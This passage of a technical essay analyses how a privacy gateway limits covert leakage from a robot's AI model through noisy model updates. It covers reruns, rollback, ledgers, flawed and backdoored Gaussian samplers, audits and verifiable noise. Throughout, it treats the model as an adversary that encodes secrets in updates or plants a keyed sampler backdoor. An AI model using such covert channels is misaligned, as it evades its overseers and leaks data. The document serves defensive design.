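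If the grid spacing equals the noise scale, the result is very close to ordinary Gaussian noise, with about 8% more variance. The program needs an average of 2 secret bytes per number, compared with about 40 for the JAX Privacy sampler. Training an image classifier and fine-tuning a language model took 3% to 7% longer than with ordinary, insecure noise, with no significant loss of accuracy. Opacus's secure mode was slightly slower than the dithered mechanism.

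The design suits the gateway because the rounding happens after the noise is added, so the 0.72-bit ceiling holds even if the robot knows the dither in advance. The dither could come from a public beacon, but the robot must not choose it, because the dither is visible in the release and the robot could encode a message in it.

The coarse grid would also limit the damage if the noise became known. A clipped update can move a released number to a different grid point only if the noisy value lies close to the boundary between two points. Counting the combinations of such moves that the clip allows shows that an update could leak at most about 33,000 bits, instead of 8 million. That is still more than enough to leak a door code, so the noise has to stay secret, but leaking a model with a million parameters would take about 1,000 nights rather than 4.

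### Noise without a seed

With the dithered mechanism, the robot's gateway needs only about 2 megabytes of secret randomness a night. Garfinkel and Leclerc mention a plug-in quantum generator that produces 350 million random bits a second, so it could supply that amount in about a twentieth of a second. The gateway could therefore take every secret bit from a physical source instead of expanding a seed. The counting argument would then no longer apply, and a recipient who had stored the releases would gain nothing from a faster computer or a broken cipher.

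The designer would then have to trust the physical source. Researchers have proposed certified randomness to reduce the need for that trust. In one form, a quantum device performs an experiment. Given a few physical assumptions, the results show that the device's output cannot all have been fixed in advance, even if its manufacturer was dishonest. In another, a quantum computer answers challenges so quickly that no known method could have produced the answers without fresh randomness. A faster computer built later would not undermine that argument, because it depends on the computers available when the device answers.

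Certified bits protect against future computing power only if the gateway uses them directly as noise. If it uses 256 of them to seed a CSPRNG, the protection again depends on what a recipient can compute. A certificate also does not guarantee that the bits stay secret. If a company runs the quantum computer and sends the results to the gateway, the company sees the bits too, and a recipient who obtained a copy from its records could remove the noise.

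## One draw per update: retries, reruns and reused noise

The 0.72-bit ceiling applies when the gateway draws noise once for each update and the recipient sees only that result. Computers often repeat work, for instance when a connection drops or a machine restarts from a backup. A repeat can undo the protection even if every noise value is perfectly random and secret.

### Fresh noise on the same update

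Suppose the gateway releases the same update n times, with new noise each time. The recipient can average the releases. The update is unchanged in the average, but the variance of the noise falls from σ² to σ²/n. With Gaussian noise, the average contains everything that the n releases reveal about the update, so the original formula applies with the smaller variance:

covert capacity ≤ (d/2) · log₂(1 + nC²/(dσ²)) bits

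In the standard case, 10 releases of the same update allow 7.2 bits, 1,000 allow about 720, and a million allow 500,000. A thousand different updates, each released once, would also allow about 720 bits, so a rerun is no worse than an extra export as long as somebody counts it.

*Elephants Do Not Forget* measured the effect on ordinary statistics. The attacker restored an old copy of the privacy budget to repeat counting queries about the ages and incomes in 1,000 records. At ε = 0.5, a single answer about incomes had a relative mean squared error of about 0.25. The error fell as the attacker averaged more answers, up to ten. In theory, averaging ten answers cuts the error to a tenth.

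Duplicates do more damage when they enter the mechanism together. If a gateway adds noise once to the total of many robots' updates, submitting one robot's update ten times gives it ten times the weight. Its ceiling rises to 72 bits, compared with 7.2 for ten separate releases. Eichner and colleagues require their system to block such duplicates, because the noise is sized for one contribution from each participant.

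### The same noise on different updates

If fresh noise averages out, an obvious remedy is to use the same noise every time. Repeating an update would then produce an identical release and reveal nothing new. But if the gateway adds the same noise z to two different updates, x₁ and x₂, the recipient can subtract one release from the other, as with two gateways that share a seed:

(x₁ + z) − (x₂ + z) = x₁ − x₂

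The robot could make its first update all zeros, and the first release would then be the noise itself. It could do this just by missing a night, because the gateway replaces a missing update with zeros. Every later update released with the same noise could then carry about 8 million bits.

Eichner and colleagues make the same argument about database queries. An analyst who can repeat a query with fresh noise can average the answers to reduce the noise. If the system reuses the same noise, an operator who chooses whose data goes in can run the query with and without a particular person, then subtract one answer from the other to cancel the noise. They conclude that a system needs verifiable proof of the maximum number of times an analysis can run.

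Reusing noise is safe only when the whole output is reused with it. The gateway can save tonight's finished release, erase the noise values, and resend the saved copy whenever a transfer fails. The recipient then gets the same numbers every time. The Sealed Inference Frame memoises labels on the same principle, to prevent the noise from being averaged out.

The gateway could instead compute the noise from a secret key and the update, so that identical updates get identical noise and different ones get unrelated noise. This protects against accidental repeats, but a robot could change one number by a single grid step and get a new draw on an almost identical update. The gateway would also have to keep the key, and a leak would expose every past release. Storing the release and allowing only one per night avoids both problems.

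### Choosing among several draws

Another failure occurs when the recipient sees only one release, but somebody chose it from several. For example, the gateway might draw noise k times for the same update and let a program that works with the robot pick which version to send. The program and the recipient could agree beforehand on what each possible release means, and the program would pick a version that matches the message it wants to pass on.

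Let p(y) be the probability density of release y when the gateway draws once, and q(y) its density when someone picks from k draws. The chosen release can fall in a given region only if at least one of the k draws fell there. The chance of that is at most k times the chance for a single draw, so

q(y) ≤ k · p(y)

whatever rule the program uses to choose. The choice changes the distribution by an amount of information equal to the average of log₂(q/p), which cannot exceed log₂ k. If the update is all zeros, the whole message has to come from the choice, so log₂ k bits is the ceiling. A choice among 1,000 versions could carry at most about 10 bits.

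When the update also carries a signal, the total can be somewhat more than log₂ k plus 0.72, because the program can pick the draw that happens to push the release furthest in the update's own direction. Allowing for this gives

covert capacity ≤ (√(ln k) + C/(σ√2))² / ln 2 bits

| Draws to choose from (k) | Ceiling for the choice alone, in bits | Ceiling for choice and update together, in bits |
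|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 28 |

Always picking the one of 1,000 draws that best matches the update's direction would already allow nearly 14 bits, so adding 10 and 0.72 would underestimate the risk.

These ceilings hold under four conditions. The robot must commit its update before it learns anything about the draws, since otherwise it could tailor the update to the noise and the ceiling would be millions of bits. The recipient must never see the rejected versions, because the ceiling for all 1,000 together is about 720 bits. The number of draws must have a fixed maximum, and each draw must come from the correct distribution.

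#### Crashes, timeouts and quality checks

Selection among noise draws can happen even if nobody planned to offer several versions of an update. For example, an engineer might have the gateway test each noisy update and draw new noise if the update makes the model worse. A robot that knows the test can exploit this selection. The gateway should instead test the clipped update before adding noise, and replace it with zeros if it fails.

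A time limit can have the same effect. If some noise values take longer to generate than others, a program that restarts at the limit will discard the slow draws more often. The gateway should allow enough time for any draw to finish.

If a crash occurs after the noise is drawn but before the update is released, drawing again is harmless as long as whoever caused the crash knew nothing about the noise, because the second draw is no more useful to them than the first. If they could see each draw, they could keep causing crashes until one suited them. If part of the first release had already reached the recipient, a new draw would also give the recipient two noisy copies of the same numbers.

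The gateway therefore has to finish and save the release before sending any of it, and hide the saved copy from the robot until it starts sending. After a crash, it sends the saved copy if there is one. If there isn't, it can safely draw new noise, as long as nobody could have observed the lost draw.

### Rollback and forking

A rule of one release per night requires the gateway to keep a record of tonight's release. Rollback and forking can both defeat this rule. Rollback returns a program to an earlier state, such as a backup from before the release. Forking starts several copies from one state, each of which runs as if it were the only one. Both can result from useful features, such as the snapshots Eichner and colleagues mention, which let a system recover from a crash, pause, or move to another machine.

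Either can cause both of the failures above. If the restored gateway draws a new seed, the recipient may get a second noisy copy of the same update. If the backup includes the generator's internal state, the gateway may add the old noise to a different update. The designer therefore has to protect the record of past releases and make sure every restart gets new randomness.

Encrypting and signing the record isn't enough, as the attack on the stored privacy budget showed. *Elephants Do Not Forget* compared nine existing DP systems in 2024. Only one, PySyft, kept its privacy budget in permanent storage, and none protected it from rollback or forking after a restart.

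### Google's ledger

Eichner and colleagues use a ledger, a long-running program that controls the decryption keys and records every use of the data. The ledger runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

1. The ledger generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the ledger has the private key needed to decrypt.

2. A phone checks which code the ledger runs. It also checks an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data, their privacy settings, and how many times they may use it.

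3. The phone encrypts its data with a one-time key and encrypts that key with the ledger's public key. It binds the policy to the encrypted key so that nobody can substitute another policy, then uploads everything to ordinary storage.

4. A processing program, also in a TEE, asks the ledger for the one-time key and proves which code and settings it is running.

5. The ledger checks the request against the policy and its record of past uses. If the policy allows another use, the ledger records it and sends the key. Each permission contains a unique number, so nobody can replay it.

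6. The program decrypts and processes the data. It encrypts any intermediate result under the same policy, and only the final step can release a noisy result unencrypted.

The ledger keeps its private keys and its record of uses in the same memory. An operator who restarted it to wipe the record would also destroy the keys, leaving the data unreadable. When a key expires, the ledger deletes the key and the associated records, which limits how much it must store.

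An accidental crash would destroy the keys too. To preserve them, Google runs copies of the ledger on several machines, using a hardened version of Raft, a protocol for agreeing on a single ordered record of events. The ledger handles keys rather than data, so its workload doesn't grow with the size of each upload. Grouping the data into large blocks also reduces the number of records.

If a processing program crashes after step 5, its data is lost when the policy sets the use count to one. Allowing a second use as a spare avoids that loss, but it also means the program can draw noise twice. For a gateway that exports nightly, losing one lesson is usually less harmful than allowing a second draw.

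### Saving the answer before sending it

*Elephants Do Not Forget* proposes ElephantDP, a system that avoids this dilemma by saving the noisy answer. A program in a TEE computes the answer, encrypts it together with the query, the remaining privacy budget and a counter, and writes the encrypted record to ordinary storage. The program then sends a short fingerprint of the record to a separate trusted service, the state continuity module, which accepts the fingerprint only if the counter is exactly one higher than the last one it accepted. The program sends the answer to the analyst only after the module accepts the fingerprint.

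Each part of this order prevents a particular failure:

- If the program sent the answer before updating the module, an attacker could crash it in between and restore the old budget.

- If the record contained the budget but not the answer, a crash could use up the budget without the analyst ever getting a result.

- If the record contained the query but not the answer, the restarted program would have to compute the answer again with fresh noise. An attacker could crash it after every answer and average the results.

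After a crash, a new copy of the program checks the stored record against the module's fingerprint and resends the saved answer. If an attacker starts several copies, only one can register the next counter value, and the others stop.

An attacker can still crash the program before the module accepts the fingerprint, restore the previous record and force a new draw. This doesn't help the attacker, who can't read the encrypted answer and so has no basis for deciding whether to discard it. The design must therefore reveal nothing about the answer until the module accepts the fingerprint. *Elephants Do Not Forget* recommends padding answers to a fixed length. It also computes the fingerprint from the encrypted record, because an attacker could test guesses about the answer against a fingerprint of the unencrypted record.

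ElephantDP's protection would add negligible delay for a gateway that releases one update a night. In tests, ElephantDP took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long per query as an unprotected system and answered between 15 and 160 queries a second. One test query returned 1.2 million values, slightly more than the robot's release, and took 69 milliseconds instead of 45. Updating the module took 1.4 milliseconds with three machines and 3.1 with seven.

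The main limitation is the dependence on the module. If it becomes permanently unavailable, the data owner has to set a new budget without knowing how much of the old one remained. Guessing too high would amount to a rollback, so the safe choice is to treat the whole budget as spent.

### Asking clients to audit the record

The module in ElephantDP's tests was based on Narrator, a system that keeps records on several TEEs. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) object that Narrator's protection fails if an attacker can roll back most of those machines. They propose that the participants in federated learning check the record instead.

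They study DP-FTRL, a training method that relates each round's noise to the noise in earlier rounds so that less is needed overall. This makes reruns more dangerous, because repeating a round with fake participants can reveal noise that protected real people earlier. Restarting from scratch after every crash wouldn't help, because a dishonest server could claim to have crashed and secretly finish the remaining rounds with participants it controls.

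In their design, a TEE produces a signed record for each round. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, so the records form a chain. It also names a random group of participants to audit the next round. An auditor checks which code the TEE is running and signs only if it has never signed for the same point in the chain. The TEE can complete the round only after enough of the auditors, always more than half, have signed. A second copy that started from the same point would need a second set of signatures, which honest auditors would refuse to give.

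Corrupted auditors might sign twice, so the guarantee is probabilistic. With suitable settings, Takagi and Hasegawa put the chance of failure at around one in a hundred million. If 10% of the participants are corrupted and 10% of those available drop out, their scheme needs 129 auditors. They report a small overhead per participant that stays constant as the number of participants grows.

This suits a large population of phones with different owners, but it is less suitable for a fleet of robots that run copies of one model, because the copies might all sign twice. A designer could use the robots' gateways as auditors instead, provided the model has no influence over them. A single robot with a single gateway has no such group and would need a separate counter or ledger.

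### A budget for all exports

Even if every update gets exactly one draw, the limits add up. With n updates, the total is at most

n · C²/(2σ² ln 2) bits

A designer can start from a tolerable total leakage and work back to the number of exports. If the robot must never leak more than 100 bits, the standard case allows 138 exports, after which the gateway has to stop. To allow 365 exports within the same limit, the designer must raise the noise scale from 1 to 1.62. Doubling the number of exports requires multiplying the noise scale by about 1.41 to keep the total unchanged.

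A short secret needs a much stricter budget. Over 365 exports with a noise scale of 1.62, the recipient could learn the answer to a yes-or-no question with almost complete certainty. The noise scale would have to be about 75 to keep the probability of a correct guess at or below 60% over the whole year, compared with 50% by chance.

The model should have no influence over the clip norm, the noise scale or the number of exports. The gateway should therefore release updates on a fixed schedule and count every release in a record that the robot cannot reset.

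A limit of one export per night also depends on the gateway's clock. If someone can move the clock forward, the gateway may run through many "nights" in an hour. Eichner and colleagues note that TEEs have no trustworthy source of time, so their policies limit the number of uses as well as the data's lifetime. A gateway can likewise cap the total number of exports, regardless of the date.

The budget may have to cover more than one robot. If 1,000 robots run the same model and hold the same secret, each can send the same signal through its own gateway. A recipient who combines their releases can get up to about 720 bits a night, as if one gateway had released the same update 1,000 times. Each gateway's own record would show only one export and a ceiling of 0.72 bits. When the whole fleet holds a secret, the ledger has to count exports across the fleet, and replacing a robot, gateway or model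 version must not reset the count.

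## Sampling code that looks correct and is not

Even with secret seeds and one draw per update, the gateway still needs code that turns random bits into Gaussian noise. If that code gets the distribution slightly wrong, the 0.72-bit ceiling no longer follows, because the derivation uses the entropy of exact Gaussian noise. Programmers have made such errors by accident in widely used libraries. A programmer, or an AI system that writes code, could also introduce one deliberately, and it is possible that no feasible test of the noise would reveal it.

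### Gaps in the noise

Noise samplers usually work with 64-bit floating-point numbers (doubles), which are closer together near zero. A sampler typically starts with a random fraction between 0 and 1 and applies a formula to it. Holohan and Braghin (2021), in *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy*, point out that Python's generator can produce only 2⁵³ different fractions, while there are 2⁶⁴ doubles. If each noise value comes from one fraction, most doubles can never appear as noise.

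Adding the noise to a secret number moves these gaps, so the set of possible results depends on the secret. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed this for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak than Gaussian noise and is common in differential privacy. In an example with a noise scale of 3, the result 1.5 + 2 × 2⁻⁵² is possible if the true count is 1 but not if it is 0, and the reverse is true for 1.5 + 3 × 2⁻⁵². Anyone who knows that the count is 0 or 1 can tell which it is from either result.

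Mironov found the flaw in all four general-purpose systems then available for differentially private queries, including PINQ, Airavat and Fuzz. More noise did not help. At a noise scale of one million, which should hide a difference of 1 almost perfectly, an attacker could still use a single result to rule out one of two neighbouring counts almost 40% of the time. Mironov used the flaw to extract a database of 18,000 records from PINQ. His program queried the number of records that began with each character, eliminated wrong counts until one remained, and then repeated the process with longer prefixes. It used fewer than 1,000 queries and a total privacy budget below one millionth.

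Gaussian samplers can be harder to attack because many of them combine two random fractions to produce two noise values. But a recipient who sees both noisy results can guess the secret numbers, subtract them and run the formula backwards. A wrong guess often gives fractions that the generator could not have produced, so the recipient can rule it out. A model update releases all its numbers, so the recipient sees both results.

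Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, tested such attacks on the Gaussian samplers in NumPy, PyTorch and the Go programming language. They added noise to a count that was either 0 or 1. With Go's sampler, which uses a different method from the other two, the attack reached a definite answer at least 76% of the time, and at least 99% of those answers were right. With the NumPy and PyTorch samplers, it reached a definite answer between 1.7% and 92.8% of the time, depending on the settings, and at least 89% of those answers were right.

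They also attacked training with Opacus, the PyTorch library for differential privacy. The attacker saw a noisy gradient of 26,010 numbers and had to decide which of two known batches of handwritten digits had produced it. The best success rate was 92.56%, compared with 50% by chance. Later papers often quote this figure, but it applies only when the two batches differed by one image and that image showed a different digit from all the others in its batch. When the batches held a normal mix of digits, the attack did no better than guessing.

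A robot could agree with the recipient beforehand on two updates that are as easy to tell apart as possible, instead of relying on whatever difference the data provides. Nobody has measured how much a robot could send this way, but the potential loss is large.

### Rounding in the right place

Mironov shows that rounding the noise to a coarser grid before adding it, an obvious way to remove the tiny gaps, can make matters worse. If the noise is always a multiple of 2⁻³² and two possible secrets differ by 2⁻³³, no result can come from both.

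For example, suppose the gateway rounded its noise to multiples of 2⁻¹⁶, added it to an update whose numbers are multiples of 2⁻³², and released the sums without rounding them. The noise would leave the last 16 binary digits of every number unchanged. The robot could put 16 million bits there in one night, using an update with a length of at most about 0.015.

Filling every gap in the noise isn't enough either, because the computer rounds again when it adds the noise to the secret. Near zero, adding noise to a secret of 0 can produce finely spaced doubles that adding noise to a secret of 1 can't.

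Rounding the result after adding the noise does work. Mironov's snapping mechanism rounds to a grid about as coarse as the noise itself, so a vast number of possible noise values round to each grid point and the gaps between them average out. He proved that the remaining floating-point errors add very little to the privacy loss. Holohan and Braghin object that rounding this coarsely discards much of the detail in the result and that the method is awkward to program.

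A proposed defence builds each Gaussian value from several independent ones. Their sum, suitably scaled, is still Gaussian, but an attacker has to search through many more combinations of fractions. With four fractions of 53 bits each, a brute-force search would take about 2¹⁵⁹ checks. The mismatch between the formula and the computer's arithmetic remains, so this defence relies on the search being too long to carry out.

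The gateway can avoid this problem by expressing the clipped update in whole grid steps and adding whole-number noise, which makes the addition exact. The noise comes from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which gives each whole number a probability proportional to the height of the bell curve there. With σ = 1 and a grid step of 2⁻¹⁶, the noise spans so many steps that the ceiling remains 0.72 bits for practical purposes.

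Discrete samplers can also leak information through their running time. Some simulate tossing a biased coin until it comes up heads and use the number of tosses to set the size of the noise, so larger noise takes longer to generate. Jin and colleagues timed two public implementations, one of them Google's. In an attack on a noisy sum, they estimated the size of the noise from the running time and compared it with the released result, which let them identify the right dataset up to 99.65% of the time. The attack is weaker for a long vector, where an observer sees only the total time. Making every draw take the maximum time added 10.5% to the running time in their test. Even without this fix, a gateway that releases updates at a fixed hour hides the timing from a remote recipient.

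The dithered mechanism of Kalinin and Pagh also avoids the gaps because it rounds after adding the noise. When a draw falls too close to the boundary between two grid points for 64-bit arithmetic to determine which one to round to, their program switches to higher precision.

### The Gaussian pancake mechanism

All these faults leave traces that an expert can find in the output. In *GPM*, Sun and He (2025) asked whether someone could plant a fault without leaving any. Their Gaussian pancake mechanism replaces Gaussian noise with a distribution that only the holder of a secret key can distinguish from it.

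The key is a direction w in the d-dimensional space of the update. Measured along any direction at right angles to w, the noise is exactly Gaussian. Along w, it falls into thin, evenly spaced slices, like a stack of pancakes, with almost nothing between them. For a noise vector z, the probability density is proportional to

exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ²)) · Σₖ exp(−π(k − γ(w·z)/(σ√(2π)))²/β²)

where k runs over all whole numbers. The first factor is the ordinary bell curve, and the sum cuts it into slices. The parameter γ sets how many slices there are, and β sets how thin they are compared with the space between them. For the robot's million numbers and σ = 1, the smallest γ that Sun and He allow is 2,000, which puts the slices about 0.00125 apart. With β = 0.00001, the spacing is about 250,000 times the thickness of a slice.

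Anyone who knew w could see the slices by measuring the noise along that direction. A tester who didn't know w could try other directions, but in a million dimensions almost all of them are nearly at right angles to w, and the noise along them looks like an ordinary bell curve.

Earlier work proved that any efficient test that distinguishes pancake noise from Gaussian noise, however clever, would yield an efficient quantum method for two standard lattice problems. A lattice is a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions, and finding its short vectors can be extremely hard. Cryptographers believe that no such quantum method exists, and many encryption schemes rely on closely related problems. The proof covers any number of samples that grows no faster than a fixed power of d, so collecting more outputs within that limit wouldn't help. It shows how the difficulty grows with d, but not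 how much computation a test would need at a particular size.

Sun and He imagine an attacker in the software supply chain who replaces a correct sampler with an altered one and gives the key to an accomplice. The altered sampler needs no access to the private data, and it works even with perfect physical randomness because the fault lies in how the code uses its random bits. In the robot's case, an earlier version of the model could have written the sampler, and the robot and the recipient would both know the key.

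### What the key holder gains

The key holder's attack compares two candidate inputs. The attacker subtracts each one from the release, measures the remainder along w and checks how close it is to the centre of a slice. The remainder falls inside a slice for the true input and usually falls between slices for the other.

Let t be the difference between the two inputs along w, measured in slice spacings and ignoring whole spacings. The attacker is right with a probability of at least about

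1 − 2Φ(−1.25·|t|/β)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the inputs differ by a quarter of a spacing and β = 0.1, this is already 99.8%. If they differ by a whole number of spacings, or hardly at all, the attack fails because their slices coincide.

Sun and He tested the attack on noisy histograms and on gradients from training image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

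| Released data | Numbers per release | β | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histograms | 256 to 65,536 | 0.1 | Often little better than guessing |
| Histograms | 256 to 65,536 | 0.001 or less | Close to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 gradients | 2.2 million to 39 million | 0.001 | 93% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 gradients | 2.2 million to 39 million | 0.0001 | 98% to 100% |
| CIFAR-10 gradients | 2.2 million to 39 million | 0.00001 | 100% |

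The attack did worse on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, once the model had finished learning, because the gradients were then so small that changing one image barely affected them. This would not hinder the robot, which could choose two updates that differ by half a slice spacing along w. Half a spacing is about 0.0006, well within the clip. The recipient could read the answer to a yes-or-no question almost without error, compared with 84% accuracy under honest noise.

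Sun and He designed the mechanism to tell neighbouring databases apart and did not study covert capacity, so its effect on longer messages is an inference. The robot could shift its update along w by any fraction of a slice spacing, and the recipient could read the fraction. With β = 0.00001, this would carry about 16 bits a night, 22 times the normal ceiling. Rounding the gateway's results to steps of 2⁻¹⁶ would blur the slices and leave about 6 bits. Steps as large as the noise scale would blur them completely, although someone could look for a different backdoor that survived the rounding. Sun and He leave full recovery of the original result to future work.

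They dismiss the simpler backdoor of fixing a seed in the software because it would produce the same noise every time and someone would notice. But noise generated from a secret key and an input that changes every night would not repeat. A recipient with the key could compute all the noise and read up to 8 million bits. The pancake mechanism carries far fewer bits, but it would still work if a trusted physical source replaced the generator.

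Both backdoors depend on nobody finding the key in the code. Sun and He assume closed-source software or a server operator who doesn't inspect it fully. They found that their sampler's running time differed from an ordinary sampler's. They expect this to go unnoticed because the operator has no honest version for comparison, but a gateway's designers could arrange to have one.

### What audits of outputs can find

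In a privacy audit, an auditor runs a program many times on two inputs that differ by one record and tries to guess from each output which input was used. Differential privacy limits how accurately anyone can guess. At ε = 1, an auditor who wrongly reports the record as present in 1% of the runs without it can correctly report it in at most about 2.7% of the runs with it. If the auditor does clearly better, the program cannot have the claimed guarantee.

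*Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) audited the open-source code for a new training method that seemed to outperform the state of the art by a factor of 30, and found with 99.9999999% confidence that the code did not meet its stated privacy guarantee.

The gateway's designers can run more direct tests because they can choose the updates. If they submit zeros, the release should consist of noise with a standard deviation of 1, so a missing or badly scaled noise step is immediately visible. If they submit an update of length 100, its contribution to the release should have length 1. Testing repeated runs together also matters, because noise from a reused random key can look correct in any single release. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) cites a correction to an example program for JAX, Google's numerical library, that had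 used the same key more than once.

Inspecting a program's internal steps reveals more. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source libraries this way and report 13 privacy violations in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*. Their tool runs a program on one dataset and records the result of every noise step. It then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, substituting the recorded results at the noise steps. If any other step gives a different result, that step must depend on private data without protection. The tool also checks whether the inputs to each noise step differ between the two runs by more than the program assumes.

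The faults were varied:

- In Synthcity, a library for generating synthetic data, one setting reduced the noise scale to zero.

- SmartNoise cleaned the data to limit extreme values, then calculated its result from the uncleaned version.

- IBM's library used only the lower end of a value's permitted range to set the noise for one calculation, so it could add too little.

- MOSTLY AI's synthetic data engine ran two noisy steps but charged the privacy budget for only one.

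Most of these findings came from inspecting the programs' internal state, so the count of 13 doesn't show how many an audit of outputs alone would have caught. The count is also incomplete, because Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first fault they found in each implementation.

As they acknowledge, an audit covers only the inputs and paths the auditor tried, and it could easily miss a fault that occurs in 0.01% of runs. If the recipient knew the gateway's noise on one night in 10,000, the robot could still send an average of about 800 bits a night.

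Their tool also has to save and restore the random number generator's state, which is impossible if the program draws directly from a hardware source. Auditors of such a gateway would have to substitute a generator for the test, and would learn nothing about the real source. More fundamentally, the tool is designed to find honest mistakes. No feasible audit of outputs alone can rule out a sampler whose noise a key holder can predict, because such an audit would break the underlying cipher or lattice problem.

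### Checking the sampler itself

#### A short, readable program

The pancake mechanism needs a source for its secret direction, and it must combine the numbers in the noise vector to measure the vector along that direction. An honest sampler for independent noise can generate each number, or each pair, separately, using only a few constants with known purposes. Reviewers can therefore look for unexplained data and for any step that links numbers that should be independent.

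Some samplers make this harder than others. Go's sampler uses precomputed tables of 128 entries, which reviewers would have to recompute. Samplers that produce values in pairs often save the second for the next request, so their output depends on hidden state. The shortest program isn't always the safest, since the textbook formula for two Gaussian values fits on a few lines but has the gaps described above. Even a readable sampler depends on a random number generator, a mathematics library and a compiler, any of which could contain a fault.

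#### Formal verification

A formal proof covers every possible input. Sun and He expect tools for verifying differential privacy to identify the pancake mechanism as a violation if the source code is available and the computer runs the verified code. Cebere and colleagues explain that few projects use such tools because the tools often require developers to learn specialised languages and rewrite existing programs. The gateway's sampler is small enough to make this effort more reasonable.

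A privacy proof applies to running code only if the code meets the proof's assumptions. Fuzz used a type system, a set of rules that a computer checks automatically, to limit how much one person's data could affect a query. Mironov's attack still worked on Fuzz because the analysis of its noise assumed exact real numbers. His proof for the snapping mechanism covers floating-point arithmetic, but it assumes that the computer rounds every logarithm correctly. A proof that assumes ideal random bits also does not establish whether someone can predict the bits the code actually uses.

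#### Independent implementations

Two teams could write samplers to the same exact specification, which fixes the output for every sequence of random bits, so both programs must produce identical numbers from the same bits. This check avoids the weakness of statistical tests because the tester knows the correct output for each run, not just the correct distribution. Even a pancake sampler that moved each noise vector only to the nearest slice would change thousands of the robot's million rounded numbers.

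A malicious sampler might behave correctly during tests and change later. The gateway can guard against this by running both programs every night and stopping if their outputs differ. It should not draw again, since that would let a faulty program reject certain noise values.

Agreement between two programs doesn't help if both contain the same fault. The four systems that Mironov attacked had different designs, but they all used versions of the same textbook procedure. Two samplers written by the same model could share a planted fault. Even two correct samplers would agree perfectly on noise from a predictable seed.

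Another option is to give each sampler its own random source and add both sets of noise, which doubles the noise variance. If both samplers work correctly and have a noise scale of 1, the ceiling falls to 0.36 bits. If one is entirely predictable, the other keeps the ceiling at 0.72 bits, as long as the predictable sampler cannot receive information from the robot and encode it in its noise.

Sun and He suggest a remedy without that drawback. They keep only the length of the suspect noise vector and take a new random direction from a different library. This hides the slices if the second library is trustworthy. But if the recipient can predict the direction, only the length, a single number, remains unknown, and the recipient can read almost the whole update. Adding noise from two samplers is safer because only one of them has to be trustworthy.

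#### Reproducible builds

Reviewers read source code, but the gateway runs a compiled program that someone could have altered. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. Several organisations can then compile the sampler independently and compare their results with the file on the gateway.

A match rules out changes made between the source and the finished file, but not a flaw in the source or in a compiler that all the organisations used. It also doesn't prove that the gateway ran that file on a particular night. A cryptographic proof of the sampling could establish that, but Cebere and colleagues caution that such proofs show only that a program followed its intended algorithm, not that the algorithm gives the protection its designers claim.

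## Proving that the noise was drawn honestly

The robot's owners or an outside auditor may want evidence about the noise the gateway added on a particular night. Neither tests of the sampler nor a reproducible build can show what the gateway did that night.

A released update can't prove that its noise was drawn honestly. Gaussian noise can take any value, so every release is compatible with both honest noise and noise that somebody chose. Publishing the noise would settle the question, but the recipient could then subtract it. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2023) describes the same problem in official statistics. A dishonest office could choose noise that distorts a result and, with the need for secrecy as "a perfect alibi", blame chance.

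Watching many releases doesn't help either. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, prove that a program can pass every test of its outputs and still offer no privacy. Their example is a training program that reveals the private data if its input contains a valid digital signature, and otherwise trains with differential privacy as promised. Testers without the signing key cannot produce a valid signature, so they never see the leak. A gateway with the same flaw would leave out the noise whenever an update contained a valid signature, which takes up only a few hundred bits.

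A verifier can avoid these problems by taking part in drawing the noise.

### Tossing one coin

The method uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, the same tools used to prove an update's length. A commitment to a value x is a number computed from x and a random blinding value r. It is hiding if it reveals nothing about x, and binding if its maker cannot later find a different x and r that give the same number. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An honest prover can always prove a true statement, and a dishonest one has almost no chance of getting a false statement accepted.

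Biswas and Cormode use Pedersen commitments, which have the form gˣ · hʳ for two fixed public values g and h. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden values.

Suppose the gateway is the prover and an auditor is the verifier. They need a random bit that the auditor can trust but not see.

1. The gateway picks a secret bit v and sends the auditor a commitment to it.

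2. The gateway proves in zero knowledge that the commitment contains either 0 or 1.

3. The auditor sends a random public bit b.

4. The gateway computes the noise bit as the exclusive-or of v and b, which is v if b is 0 and 1 − v if b is 1.

5. The auditor converts the commitment to v into a commitment to the noise bit. If b is 0, it stays as it is. If b is 1, the auditor divides a commitment to 1 by it.

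The noise bit is fair if the auditor's bit is fair, even if the gateway always picks v = 1. If the gateway's bit is fair and secret, the auditor cannot predict the noise bit. The gateway must commit to v before it sees b. Otherwise, it could choose v to produce whichever noise bit it wanted. Without the proof in step 2, the gateway could commit to 5,000 instead of a bit, which would add either 5,000 or −4,999 to the noise.

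In the full protocol, the gateway and the auditor generate b together. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines b. An outsider who trusts either of them can trust b.

### Binomial noise and its cost

The sum of n noise bits generated this way follows a binomial distribution with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. For large n, this distribution is very close to a bell curve, and subtracting n/2 centres it on zero.

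The auditor also needs to know that the gateway used these bits, so the gateway commits to the true value before the coin tosses. Afterwards, it releases the noisy total and the matching combination of blinding values. The auditor multiplies all the commitments together and checks that the product is a commitment to the released total. The check reveals only that total, which is public anyway.

Biswas and Cormode timed this for a single count with 262,144 coins. Proving that every commitment contained a bit took 6.6 seconds, checking those proofs took 6.7, and tossing the public coins took 5.0. The whole protocol took about 19 seconds, excluding network delays.

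With that many coins, the standard deviation is 256 steps, so a noise scale of 1 corresponds to a grid step of 1/256. At the same speed, a million numbers would take about 217 days. Halving the grid step quadruples the number of coins, so a step of 1/65,536 would require 17 billion coins per number.

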